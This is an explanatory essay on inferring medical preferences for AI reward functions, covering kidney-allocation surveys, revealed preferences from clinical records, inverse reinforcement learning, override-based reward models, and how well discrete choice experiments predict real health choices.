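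Three of the six comparisons were easy. In one, patient A would gain 20 years of life, had an elderly dependent and could work 30 hours a week, while patient B would gain 10 years, had no dependents, could not work and was much more obese. Participants chose A 99.7% of the time. The other three comparisons were contested. In one of these, A would gain 25 years to B's 20 and had two elderly dependents to B's one, but B had waited two years longer and could work 20 more hours a week. Participants chose A 63% of the time.

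Boerstler and colleagues showed people the same pairs of patients repeatedly and measured stability as the share of showings in which a person chose their more frequent pick. Someone tossing a coin would score about 59% over 20 showings. Average stability was at least 99% for the easy comparisons and between 86% and 88% for the contested ones. Individual scores on the six contested comparisons ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of them. In the smaller study, with 19 people and fewer features, the most contested comparison had a stability of 90%.

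On one contested comparison, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds on average) than over the rest (9.1 seconds), so haste does not explain the changes. The amount of information doesn't explain them either, since the options in one of the easy comparisons also differed on all five features. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found a similar pattern in a larger group. Their 404 participants completed at least three sessions and changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, more often when a comparison involved more trade-offs.

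Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people. The 73% figure is probably inflated, because the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions rather than just one. For a simulated person who followed one fixed rule, the session models agreed on 89% of pairs. The researchers took the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that real people changed how they decided, but some of it could be ordinary noise, because the simulated person never made accidental errors.

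Two weeks is a short time, and these participants had nothing at stake. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences, for example about life-sustaining treatment or where to die. Studies that asked more often found more change, partly because a single change was enough to count a patient as unstable, so each extra interview was another chance to find one. But some changes were linked to events in patients' lives. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home.

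People's views on some aims of care are more stable than on others. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, researchers followed frail older people for 24 weeks. Only 61% were consistent about whether extending life was important to them, compared with at least 80% for each of five other aims, including comfort and independence. But these were ratings of importance, so their stability is only weak evidence about how people would trade one aim against another.

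### Rules that a weighted sum cannot express

A weighted sum gives each extra dependent the same value, so it can't represent the views of some people Keswani and colleagues interviewed, who cared only whether a patient had any dependents. Half of the 20 interviewees used cut-offs or other non-linear rules. Some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, when they thought the danger of staying on dialysis became serious.

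A developer can handle cut-offs by giving each level its own weight. Interactions between features are harder to handle. Two participants thought dependents mattered only if the dependents were young, or if the patient was young enough to have young children. Another gave more weight to waiting time when the two patients were similar in other ways, so its importance depended on the other patient.

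One participant put years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependents, B would gain 16 and has one, and C would gain 12 and has two. The participant would choose B over A, because their years are close and B has more dependents, and C over B for the same reason. But the participant would choose A over C, because a gap of eight years is not close. The rule is easy to state and many people would find it reasonable, but no formula that gives each patient a single score can reproduce all three choices.

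*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents models that come closer to the way people described their decisions. The models first learn how a person simplifies each feature, for instance by considering only whether a patient has dependents and not how many, and then combine the results. On kidney decisions, they predicted choices at least as well as earlier models. Whether the fourth premise holds therefore depends partly on the choice of formula. But if the last step is the Bradley-Terry model, each patient still gets a single score, so the model cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

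### Noise, learning and construction

A person's answer may change because of *noise*, such as tiredness or a misread screen, even though her preference is the same. The remedy is to ask again and average. If she gives her usual answer 86% of the time and her slips are independent, the majority of three answers will match it about 95% of the time. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) offers a more elaborate remedy, a training method that estimates each rater's reliability and infers the true label from inconsistent ratings.

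Averaging people's answers or dropping inconsistent people only makes sense if there is a true label to find. Averaging would not remove the bias behind preference reversals, because that bias pushes nearly everyone in the same direction. Dropping inconsistent people can also change the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from a set of judgements about harmful content, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

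If someone changes their answer because they have learned something, the later answer is better informed and should replace the earlier one, not be averaged with it. But later answers aren't always better informed. In one study that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to switch towards aggressive treatment.

If a person *constructs* her preference during the task and gives two different answers, neither is more real than the other, and a different question might have produced a third. A developer then needs to know why she answered as she did, which is why some reward models are built from reflective dialogue. Her reasons may show that she cares about two things and has not decided between them, or that she was guessing at a fact the survey left out.

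These causes can be difficult to tell apart. *Heterogeneity and changes in preferences for dying at home* describes an experiment in which 183 members of the Dutch public read or watched stories about places to die. Afterwards they were more negative about dying at home and more positive about hospices. They may have learned what a death at home can involve, or a vivid story may have swayed them.

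Keswani and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with kidney choices. Over several sessions, their steadier participants relied more and more on the feature they considered most important. A developer should use the later answers if these participants had worked out what they cared about, but the earlier ones if they had grown tired and taken a shortcut. The recorded choices would look the same either way, so the researchers also want people's reasons. But those reasons are imperfect evidence too, because the participants with the steadiest answers tended to name more features as important than their choices suggested they had used.

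### Close calls

A defender of these surveys can reply that people mostly waver when they have little reason to prefer either option, and the kidney studies support this. Answers to easy comparisons hardly ever changed, and Boerstler and colleagues found that a person's answers were less stable the closer the two patients scored under that person's own weights. Keswani and colleagues found the same in a larger study that estimated those weights from other comparisons, so the changed answers could not have made a case look close.

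The logit choice model also predicts that people will sometimes answer the same question differently. If someone chooses patient A 86% of the time, the model treats her preference for A as constant, even when she chooses the other patient. Under the model, when the gap in utility is small, a system that picks the patient she prefers less produces an outcome only slightly worse by her standards.

That defence works better when people choose between two similar drugs for themselves than when they choose between two kidney patients, because the choice matters to the patients even if the participant is indifferent. Close calls also have a disproportionate effect on the weights a developer estimates. Almost any sensible weights would predict the answers to easy comparisons, so the developer has to rely on the hard ones to estimate how many years of life offset a longer wait, and those are the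 answers that change most. The resulting errors also affect some participants more than others. When Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

The reply is weakest for serious illness, where people may move between wanting to live longer and wanting comfort, goals that can lead to very different care. Murali and colleagues conclude that clinicians should prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes instead of relying on preferences recorded in advance. For kidney allocation, Boerstler and colleagues accept a single survey when there is good reason to expect clear answers, but want researchers to repeat difficult questions on different days before anyone bases a policy on the answers.

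## Revealed preferences: what clinicians' and patients' choices show

A *revealed preference* is one that a researcher infers from a choice somebody made. If a man with a raised prostate test result turned down a biopsy, for example, the researcher infers that he preferred to wait. Hospital records contain millions of decisions made with a real patient's health at stake. Using them avoids some of the problems with surveys, because nobody has to imagine a scenario or form an opinion on the spot.

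*Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) traces the approach to two economists. In 1938, Paul Samuelson imagined watching one person shop at many prices, and showed that these purchases would restrict what the person could consistently buy at other prices. Researchers rarely have such data, but Daniel McFadden's 1974 version needs only one choice from each of many people. The analyst fits a model such as the logit to those choices, and the resulting weights can go into a reward function, just as survey weights can. Researchers have used this method to study lung allocation and the choices that AI models make.

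### Working back from a series of treatments

A doctor treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, adjusts fluids and drugs every few hours, and each dose affects the patient's later condition. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function that would explain this kind of behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and learns a policy.

Each entry in the data pairs a patient's state, such as blood pressure and recent blood tests, with the treatment the clinician gave. A computer starts with a trial reward function and works out how a clinician pursuing those rewards would act. It compares these actions with the recorded ones, then adjusts the rewards to reduce the mismatch. In a common version, the chance that a clinician gives treatment *a* to a patient in state *x* is:

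$$P(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{Q(x,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(x,a')}}$$

*Q*(*x*, *a*) is the total reward the clinician can expect, now and later, from giving treatment *a*. The sum covers every available treatment. This is the logit choice model with long-run reward in place of utility.

Researchers have used inverse reinforcement learning to study how intensive care doctors manage sepsis, low blood pressure, ventilation and sedation (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The method usually assumes that clinicians pursue their goals well, apart from some random error. If they habitually give too much fluid, the reward function that best fits their behaviour will favour giving too much fluid.

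### One choice, two sets of values

Suppose two clinicians each see a man whose true risk of high-grade prostate cancer is 8%, and both advise against a biopsy. Dr Adams thinks the risk is 3% and counts a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so her threshold for recommending a biopsy is 5%. Dr Baker thinks the risk is 10% and counts a miss as 4 times as bad, so his threshold is 20%. Their records look the same, but an AI system that correctly put the risk at 8% should recommend a biopsy if it used Dr Adams's values and waiting if it used Dr Baker's.

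An analyst who assumed that both clinicians knew the true risk would conclude that both had thresholds above 8%, and so considered a miss less than 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm. That conclusion is wrong for Dr Adams, and more records of the same kind would not correct it.

Manski shows that the problem is general. He uses a game in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Many proposers offer half, and economists have taken this as evidence that people like fairness. Manski considers six types of proposer, combining two aims (selfish or fair) with three beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six offer half, including two selfish types who expect lower offers to be refused too often.

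Analysts often handle this problem by assuming that people's beliefs are correct, but that assumption is poor in medicine. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 553 US primary care practitioners, about half of them still in training. Their median estimate of the chance of breast cancer in a 45-year-old woman with no special risk factors and a positive mammogram was 50%, while the evidence-based range was 3% to 9%. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 doctors in Istanbul also overestimated the probabilities in all six scenarios.

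Another scenario in the US survey shows how this affects inferred values. A smoker has a fever and a productive cough, but her chest X-ray is negative. The practitioners' median estimate of the chance of pneumonia was 50%, compared with 10% to 19% based on the evidence, and 72.5% would have prescribed antibiotics. An analyst who assumed these prescribers knew the risk was 10% would infer that they considered untreated pneumonia at least 9 times as bad as needless antibiotics. If a prescriber believed the risk was 50%, the analyst could infer only that they considered untreated pneumonia at least as bad as needless antibiotics.

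Manski's remedy is to ask people for their probabilities and combine the answers with data on their choices. If Dr Adams had entered 3% before advising against the biopsy, an analyst could infer that her threshold was above 3% and that she considered a miss less than about 32 times as bad as a false alarm. That limit is still far above 19. To narrow the range, the analyst would need her decisions about patients to whom she gave higher probabilities, including some for whom she recommended a biopsy.

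### Skill, missing information and money

Clinicians with identical values can also behave differently because some are better at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk patients. For example, two doctors might assess the same 100 men, half with a 2% risk of cancer and half with an 18% risk, and both recommend a biopsy when they think the risk is above 5%. The more skilled doctor recognises the two groups and recommends 50 biopsies. Her colleague can't distinguish them, estimates every man's risk at the average of 10%, and recommends 100. An analyst who ignored skill would think the colleague was more afraid of missing a cancer.

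Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, point out that standard methods attribute all differences in doctors' decisions to preferences. Using evidence from radiologists, they show that an analyst can partly separate skill from preferences if patients are assigned to doctors more or less at random. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) makes a similar distinction for doctors who suspect a urinary tract infection. It models each doctor as receiving a noisy signal of the patient's condition, with less noise for more skilled doctors.

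Doctors sometimes act on information that was never recorded. Benac and colleagues imagine that Treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure, who make up 25% of the total, and Treatment B is best for everyone else. Doctors get every decision right, but the dataset omits blood pressure. Conventional inverse reinforcement learning may then infer that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. Their method assumes that the doctors' decisions were close to optimal and calculates how much hidden information would be needed to make the recorded decisions look sensible. A large amount suggests that the dataset is missing something important. However, the method can't recover what was missing, and it would attribute real mistakes to hidden knowledge.

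Payment rules affect choices too. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a 67-year-old with heart failure who should start an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that cuts the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26%. The primary care clinician refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. If the clinic earns a fee for each service, the referral produces billable visits and the delay carries no penalty. If it earns more when patients reach a health target quickly, the same referral reduces its earnings. Price, access and habit also make it harder to infer values from choices. A patient who takes the cheaper drug may be short of money, one who never has surgery may live hours from a surgeon, and a doctor may renew a prescription without weighing the options.

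A prescription records what the clinician ordered, which may not be what the patient wanted. Even a perfect analysis of such records would recover the priorities of the clinician, or of whoever set the rules the clinician followed.

### Why more data cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split behaviour into a reward function, which is what a person wants, and a *planner*, which is how the person turns wants into actions, including any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, and for any reward function, some planner would produce those actions.

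A doctor who prescribes antibiotics to everyone with a cough may want to prevent pneumonia and be good at it, may want her patients to get pneumonia and be consistently bad at causing it, or may want nothing and prescribe by reflex. All three explanations fit every prescription she has written, and they would still fit if an analyst could predict her next thousand perfectly.

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists normally choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails for inferring preferences, because an absurd explanation can be very simple. "She wants whatever she does" takes little more space to write down than a list of what she does, while a realistic account of her goals and biases is long. The explanation with her goals reversed is about as simple as the realistic one. They conclude that an analyst has to add assumptions about what people want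 or how they go wrong, which observation alone cannot supply.

Common sense rules out most of the absurd candidates, such as the idea that the doctor wants her patients to have pneumonia. It doesn't help an analyst choose between Dr Adams and Dr Baker, because both are sensible. That choice requires other evidence, such as the clinicians' own probability estimates.

### Priorities in order

Some decision-makers won't consider a lesser goal until the options are about equal on a more important one. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, developed a way to detect such priorities. *Lexicographic* order is the order of a dictionary, in which the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters match. Their method learns a separate reward function for each priority, and how big a difference has to be before it counts.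 With two priorities, the chance of choosing A over B is:

$$P(\text{A over B}) = P_1(\text{A better}) + P_1(\text{about equal}) \times P_2(\text{A better})$$

*P*<sub>1</sub> refers to the top priority and *P*<sub>2</sub> to the next. A logit formula with a tolerance gives each chance of being better, so A is more likely than not to count as better only if its lead exceeds the tolerance. Unlike a single score, this model can represent circular preferences, such as those of the interviewee who compared kidney patients' dependents only when the patients would gain a similar number of years.

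Hüyük and colleagues first tested the method on simulated cancer treatment. The simulated experts aimed first to keep a patient's average white blood cell count up to a set level, and only then to shrink the tumour. After learning from 1,000 comparisons between courses of treatment, the method correctly predicted 92.4% of new preferences, compared with 89.1% for a single reward function learned from the same comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning, which used the actions of simulated clinicians who chose at random half the time, reached 88.1%. The advantage is small, given that the experts followed exactly the kind of rule the method is designed to learn.

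They then applied it to US records for 2019, which covered 4,070 patients waiting for a liver and 3,942 available organs. Each time a patient received a liver, the researchers counted this as a preference for that patient over the others waiting, which gave about 2.45 million comparisons. They measured benefit as the extra days a patient would live with the transplant, and need by how soon the patient would die without it. A single reward function valued one day of need at about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the gap between patients. The lexicographic version put need first, so if one patient would die more than 65 days sooner than another without a transplant, no extra benefit to the other could make up for it.

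That matches how the US system worked. It offered livers according to a score of how sick patients were, and doctors could refuse an offer and wait for an organ that suited their patient better. This agreement is a good sign for the method, but the priority it recovered came mainly from the people who wrote the allocation rules, and nobody had asked the patients how to weigh need against benefit.

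### Overrides as preferences

When software recommends a treatment and the clinician does something else, the record shows both the rejected option and the chosen one. Most prescriptions show only the chosen option. The pair has the same form as the comparisons that developers use to train language models, and Singh and colleagues, who work for the company Altitude, propose using these overrides to train a reward model. Overrides are common. A review they cite found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts.

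They first sort overrides by cause, because only some express a disagreement about treatment:

| Type | Why the clinician overrides | What the system should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Knows something missing from the record, such as that the patient has stopped taking a drug | Its information about patients |
| Judgement | Has the same information and disagrees | The reward model |
| Workflow | Agrees, but has no time or staff today | Nothing |
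| Protocol | Must follow a local rule, such as needing a cardiologist's approval | Its information about the clinic |
| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice | Its estimate of the clinician's skill |

Clinicians don't label their overrides in this way, so the system has to infer the type from their past decisions, what they did instead and any reason they gave.

An experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, then accepts a recommendation to start a heart failure drug. A nurse practitioner two years out of training agrees with the evidence but has never started the drug alone, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. Another early-career clinician accepts, as she does with 95% of recommendations. A simple count gives two votes for the drug and one against, but only the internist's decision gives much evidence about whether the drug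 is right for this patient.

Singh and colleagues therefore adapt the Bradley-Terry model to include capability. The chance that a clinician prefers an alternative *a*′ to the recommendation *r* is:

$$P(a' \text{ over } r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\kappa)\,[R(s,a',c) - R(s,r,c)]}}, \qquad \beta(\kappa) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \kappa$$

*R* is the reward for an action, given the patient's state *s* and the clinic's payment arrangements *c*. The clinician's capability in the relevant area, *κ*, runs from 0 to 1. Suppose *β*<sub>0</sub> is 0.5 and *β*<sub>1</sub> is 2.5. When the alternative's reward is higher by 1, a clinician with a capability of 1 chooses it 95% of the time, and one with a capability of 0.2 chooses it 73% of the time. During training, *β* also determines how much each decision counts.

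The weighting is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias, in which a system stops giving good advice because too few clinicians feel able to follow it. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians have a capability of 0.2 and override the heart failure drug, while 15 have a capability of 1 and accept it. Without weighting, the overrides count for more. With the values of *β*<sub>0</sub> and *β*<sub>1</sub> above, each override has a weight of 1 and each acceptance a weight of 3, so the acceptances outweigh the overrides by 45 to 35. But if *β*<sub>0</sub> were 1 and *β*<sub>1</sub> were 0.5, the overrides would outweigh the acceptances by 38.5 to 22.5. Whether the weighting prevents suppression bias therefore depends on constants that Singh and colleagues do not estimate.

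Estimating capability is also circular, because the system judges clinicians partly by how well its own reward model predicts their decisions. A doctor who is right when the model is wrong could look incompetent. Singh and colleagues propose checking the finished model against patient outcomes, which they acknowledge requires careful causal analysis. They also warn that experts may share a bias, which the weighting would amplify. Once a system stops recommending something, clinicians can no longer show that it was wrong to stop.

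This is still a proposal that grew out of work on a single platform, and the paper tests none of its predictions. It would recover the values of clinicians the system rates as capable, adjusted for how their employer is paid. Patients have a small role. A clinician might select "patient preference" as a reason for an override, but none of the five types covers a patient who understands the advice and declines it.

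### Rewards from discharge summaries

When a patient leaves hospital or dies there, a doctor writes a summary of what happened. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, used these summaries to build a reward function for treating sepsis. Their data came from 25,370 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. A language model read each summary and scored the stay from 1 to 5:

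- 1 for a sudden or early death that might have been avoidable;
- 2 for death after a long or inevitable decline;
- 3 for survival with severe lasting damage or a move to end-of-life care;
- 4 for partial recovery; and
- 5 for good recovery.

The researchers then paired stays with different scores and used the pairs to train a reward model with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula. The model gives a reward for the patient's condition and treatment in each four-hour period, and training adjusts these rewards until the better-scored stay tends to have the higher total. Pairs counted for more if their summaries contained more information about sepsis care and their scores were further apart. A pair scored 5 and 1 counted four times as much as an equally informative pair scored 5 and 4, so this weighting treats the steps on the scale as equal in size.

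Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries to check the language model. Agreement was 0.910 between the model and the clinicians and 0.917 among the clinicians, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The clinicians used the same five definitions as the model, so this agreement shows that the model could apply the scale, but not whether the scale puts outcomes in the right order.

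Tan and colleagues used the learned reward to train a policy for giving fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). They compared it with policies trained on survival alone or on survival combined with standard measures of illness. None of these policies was used to treat patients, so the researchers looked at whether patients did worse when their doctors' doses were further from what a policy recommended.

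Each additional standard deviation of distance from the recommended doses was associated with about 62% higher odds of death for the new policy and 65% for the survival-only policy, a similar result. The new policy had a stronger link with recovery. The same extra distance was associated with 0.84 fewer days alive and free of organ support in the first week and 7.8 more hours of shock, compared with 0.62 days and 5.1 hours for the survival-only policy. The links with recovery were also strongest for the new policy among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

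These are associations, as Tan and colleagues say, and some of the advantage may come from how the outcomes were defined. Vasopressors count as organ support, and a patient receiving them counts as being in shock. The new policy tended to recommend lighter treatment, so the patients whose treatment differed most from its recommendations would often be those on high doses, who would do badly on both measures almost automatically. The researchers adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but that would not remove this overlap between treatment and outcome.

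Doctors wrote the summaries, but the values come largely from the scoring instructions, which rank every death below every survival. A patient who leaves hospital permanently dependent on a ventilator scores 3 and one who dies after a long illness scores 2, though some patients would reverse that order. Some would also rather die suddenly than after weeks of decline, but the scale ranks sudden death lowest because it might have been preventable. A patient who chooses hospice care and gets what she wanted usually scores 3, the same as someone left with catastrophic brain damage.

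## How far stated preferences match actual choices

Researchers can check a survey by comparing what people said they would choose with records of what they later chose, but they rarely do. In *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025) searched six databases up to July 2024 and found only 14 studies that compared predictions from discrete choice experiments with actual health choices.

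### The pooled results

Ten of the 14 studies compared each person's predicted choice with their actual choice. Zhang and colleagues pooled these ten and estimated that the surveys correctly predicted the choices of 89% of people who accepted a treatment, test or vaccine (the sensitivity; 95% confidence interval 77 to 95) and 52% of people who declined (the specificity; 32 to 72). The area under the curve, which combines the two measures, was 0.81, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An earlier review by Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, pooled six studies and found a sensitivity of 88%, a specificity of 34% and an area under the curve of 0.60.

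Suppose a hospital surveys 1,000 patients about a treatment that 400 of them would take. On the newer figures, the survey correctly predicts the choices of 356 of those 400 and 312 of the 600 who would decline. It wrongly counts the other 288 as takers, so 356 of the 644 predicted takers (55%) would take the treatment. On the older figures, 352 of 748 (47%) would. An AI system that treated these predictions as the patients' wishes would be wrong about roughly half the people it listed as wanting the treatment.

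Whether a developer can rely more on predicted acceptances or predicted refusals depends on how popular the option is. In this example, predicted refusals are more reliable, because 312 of the 356 patients predicted to refuse (88%) would decline. Quaife and colleagues conclude that predicted acceptances are more reliable, but 76% of the choices in their data were acceptances. If 800 of the 1,000 patients would take the treatment, then under the newer figures 88% of predicted acceptances would be correct, compared with only 54% of predicted refusals.

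The rise in specificity from 34% to 52% depends largely on three of the ten studies, all from one Dutch team. Without them, pooled sensitivity falls to 85% and specificity to 39%. One of the three, *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* (2019), did not observe real choices. De Bekker-Grob, Swait and colleagues gave about 2,500 Dutch adults a choice experiment on flu vaccination or bowel cancer screening, added one question that imitated the real decision, and tested whether the other answers predicted the reply. They made clear that both parts were hypothetical, but Zhang and colleagues counted the replies as real behaviour. The vaccination half of this study has the highest specificity in the review, at 94%.

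The two reviews also report different data from a French study of sleep apnoea treatments. Quaife's table has three patients who went without a breathing machine, while Zhang's has 81. Specificity ranged from 6% to 94% even within the newer review, so a pooled figure is a poor guide to how the next survey will perform.

Surveys predicted acceptance better for prevention, such as vaccines and screening, than for treatment. In the four treatment comparisons in Zhang's review, they predicted only 121 of 218 acceptances (56%). That figure is more relevant to a system that recommends treatments, but it comes from just three studies, one of them about a short conversation with a pharmacist about drinking alcohol.

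### Compared with a single guess

The percentage of correct predictions can make a survey look more informative than it is. If 84% of parents vaccinate their babies, someone who predicts that every parent will do so is right 84% of the time without asking anyone. The table below compares the surveys with this kind of guess, labelled "best single guess", which assumes that everyone makes the more common choice. The counts come from Zhang's review and exclude the 2019 study.

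| Decision | People | Survey correct | Best single guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B vaccine for newborns | 247 | 80% | 84% |
| Lifestyle programme for diabetes | 54 | 74% | 76% |
| Flu vaccination | 377 | 87% | 65% |
| Bowel cancer screening | 568 | 90% | 92% |
| Treatment to prevent active tuberculosis | 204 | 83% | 75% |
| Chlamydia screening | 111 | 81% | 96% |
| Heart health check in a pharmacy | 133 | 43% | 71% |
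| Pharmacist's advice on alcohol | 162 | 55% | 73% |
| Breathing machine for sleep apnoea | 138 | 64% | 59% |
| Mouthpiece for sleep apnoea | 138 | 62% | 56% |

The surveys predicted choices better than guessing that everyone would make the more common choice in only four of the ten comparisons. This test is a little harsh, because nobody knows which choice is more common until people have chosen, and finding that out is one reason to run a survey. But a system that tailors its advice has to distinguish between patients, and a survey is a weak basis for that if it predicts less accurately than making the same guess for everyone.

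### Two vaccines and a lifestyle programme

For *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences* (2015), Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues wrote to the parents of 2,000 newborns in the Netherlands, when the national programme offered the hepatitis B vaccine only to high-risk groups. The 896 parents in the analysis each compared four pairs of scenarios. The scenarios differed in what the parents would know about infection risk and side effects, who vouched for the vaccine, and whether their friends were vaccinating. After each choice, parents rated how certain they were that they would vaccinate, and the researchers counted a rating below 6 out of 10 as a refusal. They later offered the actual vaccine to parents who had agreed to a follow-up study, and checked the national register.

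The study could compare survey answers with actual vaccination decisions for 247 parents. The survey predicted 197 of these decisions correctly, but 191 of those were decisions to accept the vaccine. It marked 23 parents as refusers, of whom 17 accepted, and it identified only six of the 39 who declined. The 247 parents were more educated and viewed vaccination more favourably than the full sample, so the comparison probably missed many of those most likely to refuse.

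Salampessy, Veldwijk and colleagues (2015), in *The Predictive Value of Discrete Choice Experiments in Public Health*, sent a choice experiment to 780 patients with diabetes, and 206 replied. Respondents chose between two programmes that differed in diet and exercise plans, group size, cost and expected weight loss, or turned both down. Their doctors or nurses then discussed a real programme with them, but the researchers learned the decisions of only 54 patients. The survey predicted that 70% would take part, and 76% did. It correctly predicted the choices of 36 of the 41 who joined, but only four of the 13 who declined. The study counted patients as joining if they had a first appointment with a lifestyle coach, so the results don't show whether anyone kept going.

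Salampessy and colleagues also estimated weights from a random half of the respondents and used them to predict the other half's survey answers. Only 45% of the predictions were right, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among three options. A model fitted to everyone's answers, which could adjust to each person, reproduced 82% of them. This suggests that average weights can be a poor guide to an individual patient's preferences, even for predicting survey answers rather than real decisions.

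The flu study in the table has the best results. In *Can healthcare choice be predicted using stated preference data?* (2020), de Bekker-Grob, Donkers and colleagues compared 377 people's survey answers with whether they actually got vaccinated. They report that their models, which allowed for differences in what people valued and how consistently they chose, predicted 91% of individual choices correctly. But 49 people acted differently from their stated choices, and counting these as errors gives the 87% in the table.

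The team then interviewed people whose actions had differed from their answers. Attitudes, intentions, support from others, plans for acting and practical obstacles all played a part in the mismatch. De Bekker-Grob and colleagues think factors outside the survey, such as religion, social norms or personal goals, are more likely to stop people than features of the vaccine.

Good predictions don't establish that the weights are right. In the 2019 survey, people's general attitude to the vaccine or screening test and their experience of it seemed crucial to predicting their choices. If a man has a flu jab every autumn, it is easy to predict whether he will have one this year without knowing how he weighs protection against side effects.

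A reward function depends on how people trade one outcome against another, but Zhang and colleagues found that none of the 14 studies compared the trade-offs people state with those they make. This comparison matters because very different weights can predict the same uptake. For the earlier example of a drug that adds 6 months of life and 10 percentage points of nausea risk, weights of 0.10 per month and −0.05 per point give a utility of 0.10 and predict that 52% of people will take it. Weights of 0.02 and −0.002 give the same utility and predicted uptake, but each added month then offsets 10 points of nausea risk instead of 2.

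### Why answers and actions differ

Economists call the difference between hypothetical and actual choices *hypothetical bias*. One cause is that survey respondents don't have to act on their answers. Quaife and colleagues cite reviews, mostly from outside health, in which the median bias in what people said they would pay ranged from 25% to 300%.

People may also give answers that let them think well of themselves. In *Do we say what we do?*, Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment that found substantial hypothetical bias for a moral cause but not for an ordinary private purchase. They tested a possible remedy on 651 Dutch adults, who chose between organ transplant policies that differed in deaths on the waiting list, quality of life after a transplant and monthly health premiums. Two-thirds of the adults, chosen at random, first read a script that explained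 hypothetical bias and encouraged them to consider what else they could do with the money. Half of this group also answered a follow-up question about the script.

People who saw no script would pay an extra €3.72 a month to prevent 100 deaths. The script lowered this by €0.93 (25%), and the script with the question lowered it by €1.33 (36%). Neither version significantly changed what people would pay for better quality of life. Nobody in the experiment paid anything, so the lower figures may be closer to what people would really pay, or people may have lowered their answers because the script suggested it. Either way, a short addition to a questionnaire could reduce the weight an AI system puts on saving lives, relative to money, by more than a third.

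People also answer surveys when they are calm. Zhang and colleagues describe a study of 248 women giving birth in Singapore. The models predicted fewer epidurals than the women had, and correctly predicted 60% to 71% of individual choices. People who are not in pain may underestimate how much pain will affect their decision.

Time can produce a similar reversal, and both reviews use the example of a smoker who plans to quit. Suppose she values the relief of smoking at 30 and easier breathing at 100, but the easier breathing would come four weeks after the relief. In one common model, *hyperbolic discounting*, people divide a future benefit by 1 plus the delay, measured here in weeks. Ten weeks before her quit date, the relief is worth 30/11, or about 2.7, and the breathing 100/15, or about 6.7, so she says she will quit. On the day, the relief is worth 30 and the breathing 100/5, or 20, so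 she smokes, even though her underlying values of 30 and 100 have not changed.

Other gaps arise because the survey left something out. In a Dutch study of hospital choice that Zhang and colleagues summarise, the model predicted that 58.5% of breast cancer patients would choose a hospital known for high-quality care, but only 21.7% did. Most went to hospitals described as nearby. They may have cared more about travelling than their answers suggested, or a doctor may have referred them. Another team abandoned a survey on prostate cancer treatment during testing because doctors and partners influenced men's choices too much to ignore.

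Some people want a treatment and still don't get it because they are ill, have no time or live too far away. Salampessy and colleagues point out that such barriers can make declining more attractive without changing the relative importance of a programme's features. A survey could therefore be right about how people trade off those features even if it wrongly predicted uptake.

People's information can also change between the survey and the actual choice. When Lambooij and colleagues offered parents the real vaccine, an ethics board required them to stress that insurance covered any harm from the study and to ask parents to tell their family doctor if they accepted. These messages may have put off parents who had meant to vaccinate. Taking part in the survey may also have led doubtful parents to read about the vaccine and change their minds.

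### Combining answers and records

*Joint estimation* means fitting one model to both survey answers and real choices. Surveys can vary each feature independently and include drugs that don't exist yet, while records show how many people accept an option in practice. In an early health example that Salampessy and colleagues cite, Mark and Swait (2003) combined both kinds of data on medicines for alcoholism and concluded that stated preferences could help forecast a new drug's market share.

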